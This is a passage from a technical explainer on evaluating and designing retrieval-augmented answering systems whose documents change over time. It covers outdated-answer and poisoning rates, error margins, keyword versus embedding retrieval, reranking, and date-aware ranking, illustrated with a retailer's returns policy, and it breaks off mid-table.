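| Qwen 2.5 7B, one distractor and one outdated passage | 54.46 | 25.65 | 19.89 | 34.57 |

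The outdated passage lowered Qwen's accuracy by 23 points and its score by 39. The score fell more because many right answers became wrong ones instead of abstentions. In another setting, with more distractors and the newest passage first, Qwen's score fell to −2.77, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as worse than random guessing. A more useful comparison is a system that declines every question, which would score zero.

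Readers need the rates of right, wrong and declined answers alongside the score. A system that gets 75% of questions right and 25% wrong scores 50, as does one that gets half right and declines the rest. The score also treats all wrong answers the same, so it can't replace the outdated-answer rate.

The penalty of −1 also determines when a system should answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining only when p is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses c times as many points as a right one earns, the threshold becomes c / (1 + c). With c = 3, the system should answer only when it is at least 75% likely to be right. Operators should choose c before seeing the results, and one whose documents include drug doses would want a higher value than one who answers questions about opening hours.

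### Whether retrieval helped or harmed

Retrieval could correct ten answers and make ten others wrong without changing the total number of correct answers. To detect this, the tester has to compare the answers to each question with and without documents.

Ahmed and colleagues do this for outdated passages. Their poisoning rate covers only the questions that a model answers correctly without documents:

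P = (questions right without documents but not right with the outdated passage) ÷ (questions right without documents)

Suppose the retailer's model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly without any passages. Given outdated passages, it still answers 78 of those 120 correctly. It has lost 42, so P is 42 / 120, or 35%. Dividing by all 200 questions would give 21%, which would partly reflect how many questions the model couldn't answer correctly even without the passages.

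The denominator includes only questions a model answers correctly without documents, so two models' poisoning rates can be based on different questions. Comparing them on questions that both answer correctly this way is safer. The formula also counts any reply other than the current answer as poisoned, even when the model reads the old passage and declines to answer. Some of the original correct answers will have been lucky guesses. Running the questions without documents a second time shows how many answers change when nothing has been added.

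*What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) measures change in the opposite direction. Its rescue rate is the share of guaranteed failures that a method corrects. If the retailer's model is certain to get 80 questions wrong without help, and current passages correct 60 of them, the rescue rate is 75%. According to the paper, the rescue rate shouldn't be compared with ordinary accuracy because it excludes questions the model could already answer.

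A low poisoning rate may mean that a model recognizes outdated passages, or that it ignores passages in general. Ahmed and colleagues separate these with what they call the applicability gap. They give the model the same passage, question and answer options twice, changing only the date on which the question is supposed to be asked. On one date the passage is still valid, and on the other something has replaced it. The gap is

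G = R(valid) − R(superseded)

where R is the share of questions for which the model gives the passage's answer. For the retailer, this means showing the 30-day policy and asking about February 2026, when "30 days" is right, and then about April 2026, when it is wrong. The rates in this table are invented to show how the gap behaves.

| Reader's behaviour | Gives the old answer while it is valid (%) | Gives it after it is replaced (%) | Gap (points) |
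|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the passage | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Never follows the passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the date correctly | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Takes some account of the date | 90 | 70 | 20 |

The first two readers have opposite faults and the same gap, so both rates should be reported with it.

### Robustness scores

Other studies measure whether retrieval makes answers less dependable in general. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on 1,500 questions about Wikipedia. They supplied between 5 and 100 passages in three orders: as the retriever ranked them, reversed and shuffled. They calculated three scores:

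- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it. A case is one question with one number of passages in one order.
- Size robustness is the share of cases in which the answer is at least as good as it was with every smaller number of passages. It leaves out the answers without documents.
- Order robustness is the average of 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a question's score across the different orders. If the answer is right in all three orders, or wrong in all three, the value is 1. If one order gives a different result from the other two, it is about 0.06.

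All 11 models scored above 80% on these measures, and Cao and colleagues conclude that operators needn't worry much about the number or order of passages. That conclusion doesn't apply to an index with several versions of a document, because their passages came from a single Wikipedia snapshot and the test had no pairs of old and new versions.

The scores can also be high when a model fails consistently. An answer that is wrong without documents can't get any worse, so it always counts as "no degradation". If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without documents and retrieval spoils a share L of those answers, its no-degradation rate is 1 − a × L. A model that starts with 90% correct and loses a fifth of those answers scores 82%, while one that starts with 20% correct and loses half scores 90%, even though it keeps a smaller share of its correct answers. Cao and colleagues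 found that some large models scored below smaller ones because they had more right answers to lose. Order robustness has a similar weakness, since a system that answers "30 days" in every order gets full marks whether or not that answer is correct.

These scores do show losses that an average hides. Mistral Large, for example, did worse with documents than without them on about 14% of the questions. If it had kept all its original right answers, its accuracy with retrieval would have been about 12 points higher.

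Zeng and colleagues also report "robustness", but they define it more strictly. A model that knows the answer without documents must still give it, whatever the passages contain. A model that doesn't know must answer correctly if the passages have the answer and otherwise say that it isn't available. The best of their nine models, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.566, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.542. Part of the gap between these scores and Cao and colleagues' 80% comes from the definition, because a question that a model gets wrong both with and without the right passage passes Cao and colleagues' test but fails this one. The questions and altered passages also differed between the two studies.

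All these measures compare answers with an answer key. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) uses a measure that needs no key, called excess answer churn. It is how much a system's answers differ between two versions of its index, beyond how much they differ between repeated runs on the same version.

### Putting an error margin on the drop

A drop measured on a few hundred questions could be partly chance. Since the same questions are asked before and after the update, the margin should be based on how many answers changed. Let b be the number of questions that went from right to wrong, c the number that went from wrong to right, and n the total. Then

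drop = (b − c) / n

95% margin = ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose the retailer has 400 questions, and the number answered correctly falls from 360 to 300. If 70 answers became wrong and 10 became right, the drop is 15 points, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. Treating the two runs as if they used different questions would needlessly widen the margin to 5.2 points.

Zheng and colleagues don't report b and c, but their totals limit what the counts could be. With Ada-002, GPT-4o answered about 809 fewer of the 3,005 questions correctly after the update. It had only 103 wrong answers before the update, so c is at most 103, and the margin on the 26.9-point drop is between 1.6 and 1.8 points. Reranking's half-point gain before the update is only 16 questions, and its margin could be as large as 0.9 points, so there may have been no gain. Reranking's 4.1-point gain after the update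 is larger than its margin, which is about 2.3 points even if the two runs are treated as separate samples.

With smaller tests, whether a drop is convincing can depend on how many answers changed in each direction. The percentages that Hu and colleagues report for GPT-5.4-mini fit a set of 144 questions, so the fall from 70.8% to 64.6% is a net loss of nine correct answers. McNemar's test compares the number of answers that became wrong with the number that became right, and gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If nine answers became wrong and none became right, the probability is 0.4%, which is strong evidence of a real drop. If 15 became wrong and six became right, the net loss is the same, but the probability is 8%, which is weak evidence. Ahmed and colleagues publish such counts. In one comparison, 28 answers got worse and 12 improved, a split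 with a probability of 1.7%.

For a single percentage, such as an outdated-answer rate, they use the Wilson interval, which is more reliable than the usual formula when there are few questions or the rate is close to zero. If Yadav's 40% rate of outdated answers about function names came from 30 scenarios, the interval runs from 25% to 58%.

These formulas treat every question as independent, but ten questions about one policy page are likely to fail together if the retriever misses that page. Resampling by document accounts for this. The tester randomly draws as many documents as the original set contains, allowing repeats, and calculates the drop on their questions. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the middle 95% of the results as the margin. The edited textbooks have more questions than passages, so the margins calculated above are probably a little too narrow.

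Language models also make mistakes when they grade free-text answers, and adding more questions won't fix these. Cao and colleagues found that two such graders agreed on 93% of 2,000 answers, and the grader that Ahmed and colleagues used matched human labels for 92.5% of 200. A grader that accepts "30 to 60 days" as correct would make an update look less harmful than it was. In the retailer's test, only 80 of the 400 results changed between right and wrong, so a person could read them all. A sample of the unchanged results is worth reading too, because an answer of "30 to 60 days" would be among them if the grader had wrongly accepted it.

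## Choosing between keyword, embedding and reranked retrieval

When Zheng and colleagues tested edited textbooks, passages the retriever missed caused more than half of the accuracy lost after the update, for every combination of reader and retriever. An operator therefore has to decide whether to search by keyword or by embedding, and whether to add a reranker. Published comparisons disagree about which works best, and much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers worded the questions and split the documents.

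### What a document change does to each score

BM25 adds up a score for every word that the question and the passage share. In a common version, the formula is

score = sum over the question's words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

IDF = ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length, and A is the average passage length in the index. N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. The setting k₁, often 1.2, limits the credit for repeating a word, and b, often 0.75, controls the penalty for long passages.

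Suppose the retailer's index has 1,000 passages, of which 200 contain "return" and one contains "Parcelhub", the name of a new drop-off service. The weights are 1.6 for "return" and 6.5 for "Parcelhub". In a passage of average length, a word's first occurrence adds its full weight to the score, and a second adds only 38% of that weight. In a passage twice as long, a single occurrence adds 71% of the weight.

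When a document changes, the software recounts N, n and A without any training. Customers can find "Parcelhub" as soon as the first passage about it is in the index. If 100 of the 1,000 passages later contain the word, its weight falls to 2.3. Old copies left in the index also reduce the weight of the words they contain. An edit that replaces "return" with "refund" throughout the policy can hide it from customers who ask about returns.

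Dense retrieval compares the question's vector q with the passage's vector d, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The similarity score is close to 1 when the question and passage vectors point the same way. Developers train the embedding model on pairs of questions and passages, adjusting its weights so that the vectors in matching pairs move closer together and those in other pairs move apart. After an edit, the software computes a new vector only for the changed passage. The model's weights don't change, so the position of a new term depends on what the model learned before the term existed. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), a survey of retrieval design, describes the growing mismatch between the fixed model and newer text as temporal drift.

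*When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Willow, Google's quantum computing chip. A retriever that learned the word from texts about Taylor Swift's song "Willow" may return the song when someone asks how Willow works. Retraining the embedding model can fix this, but the operator must then embed the whole collection again, because vectors from the old and new weights aren't reliably comparable.

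### The textbook comparison

Zheng and colleagues tested eleven retrieval methods on their 3,005 questions. SPLADE is a trained model that gives each text a weighted list of words, including related words the text doesn't contain. Contriever-msmarco is Contriever with further training on MS MARCO, a large set of web search questions.

| Retriever | R@1 (%) | R@5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, an older word-counting method | 65.82 | 88.72 |
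| BM25 | 82.73 | 95.27 |
| BM25 after a language model rewrites the question | 78.87 | 94.21 |
| SPLADE | 78.04 | 90.12 |
| Contriever | 53.18 | 81.80 |
| Contriever-msmarco | 76.17 | 93.54 |
| Mistral-embed | 78.74 | 95.31 |
| Ada-002 | 79.23 | 95.44 |
| Ada-002, top six reranked by BM25 | 84.43 | 96.04 |
| Contriever, tuned on this collection | 84.19 | 98.96 |
| Contriever-msmarco, tuned on this collection | 87.95 | 99.50 |

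BM25, a keyword method, ranked the right passage first more often than any embedding model that Zheng and colleagues hadn't tuned. It led Ada-002 by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points if the two results are treated as separate samples. When each method retrieves five passages, the difference is only about five questions in 3,005, so the choice between these two matters mainly to operators who give the language model only one or two passages. Reranking Ada-002's results with BM25 scored 5.2 points higher than Ada-002 alone but only 1.7 points higher than BM25 alone, and the smaller gain could be chance.

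Zheng and colleagues attribute BM25's strength to the specific terms of school subjects. It probably also helped that they built each question from facts in a passage, so the two tend to share words. A student who hasn't read the chapter may word the question differently. They also give only one score per retriever, without separate scores for before and after the edits, so the table doesn't show whether the edits made any retriever worse.

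The highest-scoring retriever was tuned on the test collection, so it is hard to tell how fair the comparison is. Tuning raised Contriever's R@1 by 31 points and Contriever-msmarco's by 12, but Zheng and colleagues do not mention holding any questions back from training. If they trained only on the passages, the result is relevant to any operator, who also has the documents before customers ask about them. If they trained on the test questions paired with their passages, the 99.5% score may mostly reflect pairs the model had already learned. An operator can avoid this uncertainty by tuning on questions about some documents and testing on questions about others. For a changing collection, a better test is to tune on this month's documents and test on next month's changes.

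The averages also hide large differences between types of question.

| Question type | Average length | BM25, R@1 (%) | Mistral-embed, R@1 (%) | Ada-002, R@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Direct | 12.1 | 79.34 | 82.13 | 82.30 |
| Multi-hop Direct | 16.7 | 85.04 | 79.08 | 80.76 |
| Multi-hop Distant | 16.9 | 86.30 | 79.38 | 80.08 |
| Multi-hop Implicit | 17.5 | 75.78 | 80.81 | 80.10 |
| Distant Implicit | 21.0 | 84.23 | 72.85 | 73.01 |

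Zheng and colleagues conclude that BM25 does better on longer questions and embeddings on shorter ones. Ada-002 beats BM25 by 3 points on the shortest question type and trails it by 11 on the longest, but BM25's lowest score was on the Multi-hop Implicit questions, which are the second longest. The number of distinctive words a question shares with its passage may matter more than length. Long questions usually share more of them, but some of their words can describe something the passage doesn't mention, such as who discovered an element. Results also varied by subject, with BM25 beating Mistral-embed by 8 points in biology and losing to it by 9 in physics.

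### The opposite result on Wikipedia

Tang and colleagues compared BM25 with Contriever on their questions about people, and Contriever did much better. They scored the final answers rather than the retrieval, and gave the reader model the top 15 passages of 256 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They searched two collections, one of about 15,000 Wikipedia articles that contained the answers and a larger one that added 370,000 articles chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on single-fact questions with Llama 3.1 8B as the reader.

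| Facts | BM25 (%) | Contriever (%) | BM25, larger collection (%) | Contriever, larger collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 59.4 | 77.9 | 51.8 | 68.9 |
| Evolved | 36.1 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 44.3 |
| Uncharted | 44.9 | 72.7 | 35.9 | 64.9 |

Both retrievers lost 5 to 9 points when the collection grew, so a trial on a small sample of documents will probably overstate any retriever's performance. Contriever's lead was largest on the uncharted facts, although its developers released it in 2022, before those facts existed. A fixed embedding model can evidently find new facts when the text expresses them in ordinary words, such as a player joining a team. The Willow problem, by contrast, concerns new terms or old terms with new meanings.

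Contriever's lead over BM25 was smallest on the evolved facts, at 13 points. About 24% of its answers on these facts gave an outdated value, compared with 18% of BM25's. If Tang and colleagues had also accepted outdated answers, the lead would have been 19 points.

The number of passages explains part of the disagreement with the textbook results. On the textbooks, untuned Contriever trailed BM25 by 30 points when only the first passage counted, but by 13 when the first five did. Ranking errors matter even less when the reader receives 15 passages. The exact model matters too, since the two published versions of Contriever differ by 23 points on the textbooks.

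But these differences don't explain why Contriever came out ahead. The wording of the questions is probably a better explanation. Tang and colleagues generated questions such as "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" from templates, then used a language model to smooth the wording. The name appears in many passages, and the one with the answer may say "married" instead of "spouse", so BM25 has few useful words to match. Cutting biographies into short pieces can make this worse, because a piece may contain "he married" without the man's name. The textbook passages were longer, averaging 437 words, and kept a topic's terms together.

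Neither study varied these conditions one at a time. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so for code search, where the task is to find the files that a described change affects. It scored rankings by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives most credit to right results near the top of the first ten. When both methods searched 1,000-character pieces, a small embedding model led BM25 by 0.12 on edited problem descriptions. When BM25 instead searched whole files, which was its best or nearly best setting, the lead fell to 0.03, which could be chance. On developers' own, rougher descriptions, the lead fell from 0.13–0.19 to 0.06–0.13. Whole files did not suit the embedding model, which cuts off long inputs. On one project, it lost to BM25 by 0.15 when it had to embed them. A comparison that gives both methods the same pieces may therefore favour one of them.

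Xue and colleagues also tested the effect of vocabulary directly. They expanded each query with function names, file names and error terms that a language model predicted the relevant code would contain. BM25's score rose by 0.11 to 0.19, enough to match or pass the embedding model in all four sets of Python queries. The embedding model gained only 0.03 to 0.07 from the same additions. The technique also worked on changes proposed after the language model's release, though its training data may have included the projects. In a collection where names change, the technique may add the former name of a renamed service, because the extra words come from the model's training data.

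Longer queries alone don't help BM25. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of research agents on about 100,000 web documents, used complete questions averaging 132 tokens as search queries. BM25 found 1.2% of the supporting documents in its top five results, and Qwen3-Embed-8B found 14.5%. Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, got nearly the opposite result from the same collection. They let agents write their own queries, which tended to be keywords and quoted phrases, and split the documents into passages of at most 250 words. BM25 then beat the trained retrievers in most cases. They also found that earlier work had run BM25 with settings that corrected badly for document length, and that better settings made it highly competitive on whole documents too. When they turned the agents' keywords into ordinary questions, the trained retrievers improved significantly.

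Misspelled queries hurt both keyword and embedding retrieval. Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters!*, tested systems in which the model decides when to search. On one set of multi-step questions, spelling errors lowered the accuracy of QwQ-32B from 63.4% to 50.6% with BM25, a keyword method, and from 59.2% to 45.8% with Contriever, an embedding method. An operator who expects customers to make typing errors should include such errors in the test and shouldn't rely on embeddings to compensate for them.

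### Similar is not the same as true

Embedding models are often built from language models that know many facts, so they might prefer accurate passages. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025) tested this on 12 embedding models and rerankers and the language models behind them. Each question gave the start of a text and four possible next sentences, one true and three with a small error. For example, one false sentence replaced "Telegraph" with "Wireless" in the true statement that a bill "may have been known as a Telegraph Bill".

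Wu and colleagues counted the sentence a language model gave the highest probability as its choice, and the sentence closest to the opening text as an embedding model's choice. The language models typically got 60% to 70% right. The retrievers often scored between 25% and 35%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Across all 12 pairs, the retriever scored 12 to 43 points lower than the language model, with a median gap of 28.

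Wu and colleagues then added 996 sentences from other questions to the four options. The best retriever's accuracy fell only from 33.3% to 26.6%, although guessing would now succeed once in a thousand tries. They present this as a further weakness, but it also shows that the retriever was good at rejecting unrelated sentences and had difficulty with the near-identical ones. When they had GPT-4.1 reword the true sentences to be as unlike the opening text as possible, two of the models got more than two thirds of their previously correct answers wrong.

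The comparison isn't quite even, because the two kinds of model answered by different methods. A language model learns to predict the next sentence, while an embedding model learns a different task, so the 28 points don't measure how much knowledge the training erased. A high similarity score is still very weak evidence that a passage is accurate. Embeddings can retrieve the returns policy, but the operator needs another way to establish which limit is right.

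### When to retrain an embedding model

The best direct evidence on ageing comes from software documentation. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) ran the same 203 questions against two snapshots of ten code repositories, taken in October 2024 and October 2025. The questions were about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models. Between the two snapshots, the main repository shrank by two thirds, and its share of the relevant passages fell from 51% to 25% as material moved elsewhere.

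Between the two snapshots, recall at 50, the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first 50 results, fell from 17.0% to 15.4% for BM25 and from 43.2% to 42.4% for Qwen3 8B. Qwen3 came out between the snapshots and may have learned from newer text, but E5 Mistral, which is older than both, also fell only slightly, from 39.5% to 38.8%. The ranking of the 14 retrievers on this measure barely changed. A year of heavy reorganisation therefore did not make these embedding models obsolete or make BM25 the safer choice. The questions were long posts from a programmers' forum, and BM25 was far behind on them in both years.

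An operator still needs some way to notice when a model no longer fits. Ko and colleagues' method, GradNormIR, checks new documents before anyone has asked a question about them. It relies on the quantity that training tries to reduce, called the loss:

loss = −ln( e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ e^(s⁻/τ)) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between two texts that should match, each s⁻ is the similarity to a text that shouldn't match, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss is small when the matching text is clearly closer than the others.

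1. Treat a new document as if it were a question, and randomly blank out about 2% of its internal representation.
2. Take its eight nearest neighbours in the collection as matches. For each one, choose four similar but less closely related documents as non-matches.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss, meaning how strongly each of the model's weights would have to change to reduce it. Average the overall size of the gradient across the eight matches.
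4. Flag the document if the result is higher than is typical of 3,000 documents from a collection on which the retriever was trained. Retrain when more than half of the new documents are flagged.

The idea is that if a model represents a document well, its neighbours stay close despite the blanks, and the weights need little adjustment. In tests on ten collections, retrievers found flagged documents somewhat less often than others. BGE, one of four retrievers tested, placed the right document in its top 100 for 73% of all questions and for 65% of those about flagged documents. For the other three, the difference was 4 or 5 percentage points.

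Ko and colleagues then fed the ten collections to Contriever one after another. Without retraining, its recall fell to about 80% of that of a version tuned separately for each collection. Retraining kept it at around 90%. GradNormIR triggered retraining six times out of ten, and from the sixth collection onwards this selective retraining gave better results than retraining every time. Unnecessary retraining can evidently make results worse, as well as costing money.

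Each step in this experiment introduced a new subject, such as climate claims or personal finance. This is similar to a retailer starting to sell medical devices. There is no reason to expect the gradient to reflect a smaller edit, such as changing 30 days to 60 in an existing document. A simpler check suits most operators. Each month, they can write some questions about newly added documents and compare R@5 on these with R@5 on questions about older documents, for both BM25 and the embedding model. If only the embedding model does worse on the new documents, unfamiliar terms are a likely cause.

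### Combining and reranking

Since BM25 and embeddings fail on different questions, an operator might try to send each question to whichever method suits it. Xue and colleagues found no reliable way to do this. BM25 beat the embedding model outright on more than a fifth of their queries, but neither trained classifiers nor language models could predict which ones. They had more success with reciprocal rank fusion, which runs both searches every time and gives each result the score

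1 / (60 + rank in the first list) + 1 / (60 + rank in the second list)

where 60 is the usual constant. A passage ranked fifth in both lists scores 0.031, and one ranked first and thirtieth scores 0.028, so fusion rewards agreement. On the queries Xue and colleagues used for development, BM25 scored 0.507, the embedding model 0.550 and the fusion 0.609. On 539 queries that they had set aside, the fusion's advantage over the embedding model shrank to 0.019 but didn't vanish.

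Fusion can also make a good ranking worse. Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026), in *Beyond Top-K*, asked 51 questions about a 780-page government financial report made up mostly of tables. The reader model answered 26 correctly with BM25, 8 with embeddings (18 after the best tuning), and 15 with a combination of the two plus a reranker. The report contains thousands of similar numbers, and a figure's unit appears a median of 13 lines above it. Price lists and fee schedules have the same features, though the study covers only one document and the researchers wrote the questions to test their own system. Operators should check that fusion beats both keyword and embedding search on their own documents.

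A trained reranker reads the question and passage together, so it can pick up relations that two separately computed vectors miss. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) tested rerankers on 148 questions about material published after April 2025 by having them reorder BM25's first 100 results. BM25 alone scored 46.4 out of 100 on nDCG@10. MonoT5-3B raised the score to 60.8, and RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter language model, raised it to 62.7. But InRanker-3b lowered it to 32.4 and one version of ListT5 lowered it to 11.5, although both had done well on older tests.

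Abdallah and colleagues report that rerankers score 5% to 15% lower on new material. That figure comes from comparing different sets of questions, which may differ in difficulty. The two failures are more useful to an operator because they show that a reranker with a good score on a public test may not improve retrieval from a particular collection. A larger reranker can also take longer without ranking documents better. One based on Llama 3.2 1B took over 53 minutes on the whole test, while the much smaller FlashRank MiniLM took just over three minutes and ranked the right documents higher.

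Better ranking doesn't always produce much better answers. *CAR* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reorders passages by whether each one makes the model's repeated answers more consistent. This improved the ranking score by 5.5% on average, but the score for the answers' wording rose by only 0.43 points. The earlier textbook results suggest that better ranking improves answers more when the model can't rely on memory.

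### When the model runs the search

An agent that can search repeatedly may recover from a bad first result. Meng and colleagues got 57.2% of answers right with gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter open model, using BM25 on passages, their best result without reranking. Adding the reranker MonoT5-3B raised this to 68.9%, close to the 70.1% that *BrowseComp-Plus* had reported for an agent based on GPT-5. Reranking also reduced the number of searches, which offset part of the computation it added.

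Repeated searching doesn't make up for an unsuitable search tool. In Tamang and colleagues' test, an agent that could query the embeddings without limit answered 14 of the 51 questions. The same agent answered 30 when it could search for exact text, view the outline and read a chosen range of lines. A single BM25 search per question gave 26 answers at about a third of the cost, and the test was too small to show whether the difference between 26 and 30 was meaningful.

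Tools such as grep, a command that finds matching text in files, let an agent search documents directly. *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) notes that embedding search depends on the quality of the embedding model and takes time to index new text. Tamang and colleagues report that grep outperformed vector search in that study for every combination of model and agent software when the agent placed the results directly in its input. They also report that *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) improved accuracy and reduced cost on *BrowseComp-Plus* by giving agents command-line tools instead of a retriever. Direct search also suits documents that change often, because an agent reading the live files sees edits immediately, with no index to refresh.

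The language model may matter more than the retrieval tool. Xue and colleagues gave a coding agent grep, a keyword index, an embedding index or a mixture, and the share of tasks on which it changed exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points. That share ranged from 3% to 30% across four setups with three language models, tested on a subset of 30 tasks.

### What speaks for each choice

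BM25 is the sensible place to start. It needs no training, handles new names immediately, and works well when people search for exact terms, product codes or figures. It is also the baseline that any method needing more computation should beat, provided the operator has chosen passage sizes and length settings that suit BM25.

Embeddings are worth using when customers describe things in words the documents don't use. The LangChain results suggest that a current model can stay useful through a year of changes, so there is little reason to retrain on a fixed schedule. Tuning on the operator's own documents may help a great deal, but the textbook figures are too uncertain to predict how much.

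For a mixed collection of policies, guides and product pages, running both keyword and embedding search and fusing the results is a reasonable default. A reranker is worth adding if the right passage is usually among the first 50 or 100 results but not among the few passed to the model. If the passage isn't in the longer list, a reranker can't help, and the operator should check the query wording, the passage boundaries or the initial search.

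## Making the system prefer the current version of a document

A good retriever finds the returns policy, but nothing in its score favors the current 60-day version over the old 30-day one. The system needs information about time to make that distinction. An operator can use dates when ranking the results, or record which version replaced which when storing the documents.

### Why similarity can't tell old from new

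Ideally, the system would compare each incoming statement with the stored ones and replace any that it contradicts. Embeddings are a poor tool for this because changing one number in a sentence alters its embedding less than rephrasing the sentence does. For example, "Customers may return items within 60 days" contradicts the stored sentence "Customers may return items within 30 days" but differs from it by only one number, while "You have thirty days to send things back" means the same as the stored sentence but shares almost no words with it.

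Yadav measured this on 98 pairs of statements, each labelled with how the incoming statement related to the stored one.

| The incoming statement | Pairs | Mean cosine similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds detail to the stored one | 22 | 0.938 | 0.884–0.986 |
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 | 0.534–1.000 |
| Repeats it, often in other words | 32 | 0.800 | 0.489–1.000 |
| Concerns something new | 22 | 0.477 | 0.408–0.615 |

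The difference between 0.812 and 0.800 means little with so few pairs. The ranges matter more, because those for contradictions and repeats almost coincide.

Similarity separated repeats from all other pairs with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.59. This is the probability that a randomly chosen repeat has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of any other kind, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Besides contradictions, the other pairs include statements about something new, which are easy to recognize, and statements that add detail, which are usually more similar than repeats. For repeats against contradictions alone, the counts that Yadav gives at different thresholds imply an AUROC between about 0.47 and 0.58.

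Choosing a strict threshold doesn't solve the problem. The best threshold, a similarity of 0.98, selected 15 pairs as repeats, but only 10 were. A system that discarded everything above that threshold would have lost five statements containing something new and still missed 22 of the 32 repeats.

Asking a language model to judge the close matches didn't work well either. An early version of Yadav's system did this with a small model and still gave the outdated value for 25% to 60% of the questions about changed values.

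The same difficulty arises when a customer's question reaches the search engine. Ouyang and colleagues counted how often current and outdated text appeared in the top five results for their questions about Wikipedia changes. BGE-Base and BGE-M3 are embedding models.

| Search method | Current text found (%) | Outdated text found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87.1 | 88.4 |
| BM25 with a date penalty | 70.2 | 49.5 |
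| BGE-Base | 70.2 | 52.9 |
| BGE-Base with a reranker | 73.4 | 55.6 |
| BGE-M3 | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| BGE-M3 with a reranker | 77.5 | 56.8 |

The BM25 rows count whole documents and the other rows count passages, so the two groups aren't directly comparable. The passage searches probably also started from documents already filtered by the date penalty, because the search engine applied it by default.

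Without dates, BM25 found outdated documents slightly more often than current ones. The reranker raised the share of current passages by 3 to 4 percentage points, but it also raised the share of outdated ones by 2 to 3, because it was better at identifying text about the right subject and both versions fit that description. Recall at 5 would show only the increase in current passages.

### Ranking by date

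The date penalty lowers a document's score as it ages, along a bell-shaped curve. It cut outdated hits by 39 points but also cut current ones by 17, probably because a page can be old and still correct. Suppose the 60-day return policy scores 20 for its match to the question, and the penalty reduces this to 8. A newsletter from last week that mentions returns in passing and scores 10 would then rank above it.

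Ahmed and colleagues tested a gentler method that first finds the four most similar documents and then reorders them by

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit words of replacement

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the index to 1 for the newest. In an index covering 2016 to 2026, suppose a 30-day policy from 2024 has a similarity of 0.82 and the 60-day policy from 2026 has 0.80. Their scores are 0.81 and 0.90, so the current policy ranks first. But if someone had last edited the 30-day page in January 2026, both would have a recency of 1 and the old page would rank first. A system for documents that change within a year needs full dates instead of years.

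The researchers put one current and two outdated documents about each question into the index. The table shows the poisoning rates.

| Subject and reader | Correct dates: before and after reordering (%) | No dates: before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 54.0 | 67.0 → 66.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 71.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 → 56.3 | 59.8 → 57.5 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1 → 52.9 | 49.4 → 50.6 |

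With correct dates, the rate fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points, and three of the four reductions are unlikely to be due to chance. Without dates, none of the changes was statistically significant. With wrong dates, the reranker never selected the current document in any of the four subject areas tested, which was worse than ignoring dates. Wrong dates can easily arise. For example, if a company moves its archive to a new server and the software dates every file to the day of the move, a policy from 2019 looks new.

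Even with correct dates, more than half of the originally correct answers were still wrong after reordering. In an earlier, idealized test by the same researchers, a recency rule had cut poisoned answers to zero, from 16 of 66 for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for Claude. They treat that result as a proof of principle, not an estimate of what an operator should expect.

### Ranking by when a rule applies

A preference for recent documents also fails when the question is about the past. For example, a customer asks in April 2026 about a coat bought on 20 January, and the retailer applies the limit that was in force on the day of purchase. The right answer is 30 days, but the newest policy gives 60.

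Nam, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyRAG*, handle this by separating the time when a document entered the collection from the time that its text is about. They make the same distinction for the question, which has a date on which the customer asks it and may mention another. If a clause applies from s to e and the question concerns time t, the main part of their distance is

distance = 0 if t falls between s and e, otherwise the time from t to the nearer of the two dates

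For the coat, the distance to the 30-day clause is 0. The distance to the 60-day clause is 40 days, because that clause took effect on 1 March. The full formula adds further terms for the dates on which the customer asked and the document arrived. It then rescales the total to a value z between 0 and 1 among the candidates and combines it with similarity:

score = (1 − α) × similarity + α × e^(−γz)

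Here γ sets how steeply the score falls with distance, and α sets how much time counts compared with wording. A date in the question raises α, and a precise date raises it further. In the published formula, α never drops below one half. If a clause states no dates, the method uses the document's arrival date, so a careless upload can still distort the score.

Nam and colleagues tested this on 12,000 questions about laws, university rules, company policies and terms of service. They also tried simpler uses of dates. The scores are nDCG@5.

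| Method | With BM25 | With BGE-M3 embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| No use of dates | 0.209 | 0.178 |
| Dates added to the query | 0.149 | 0.135 |
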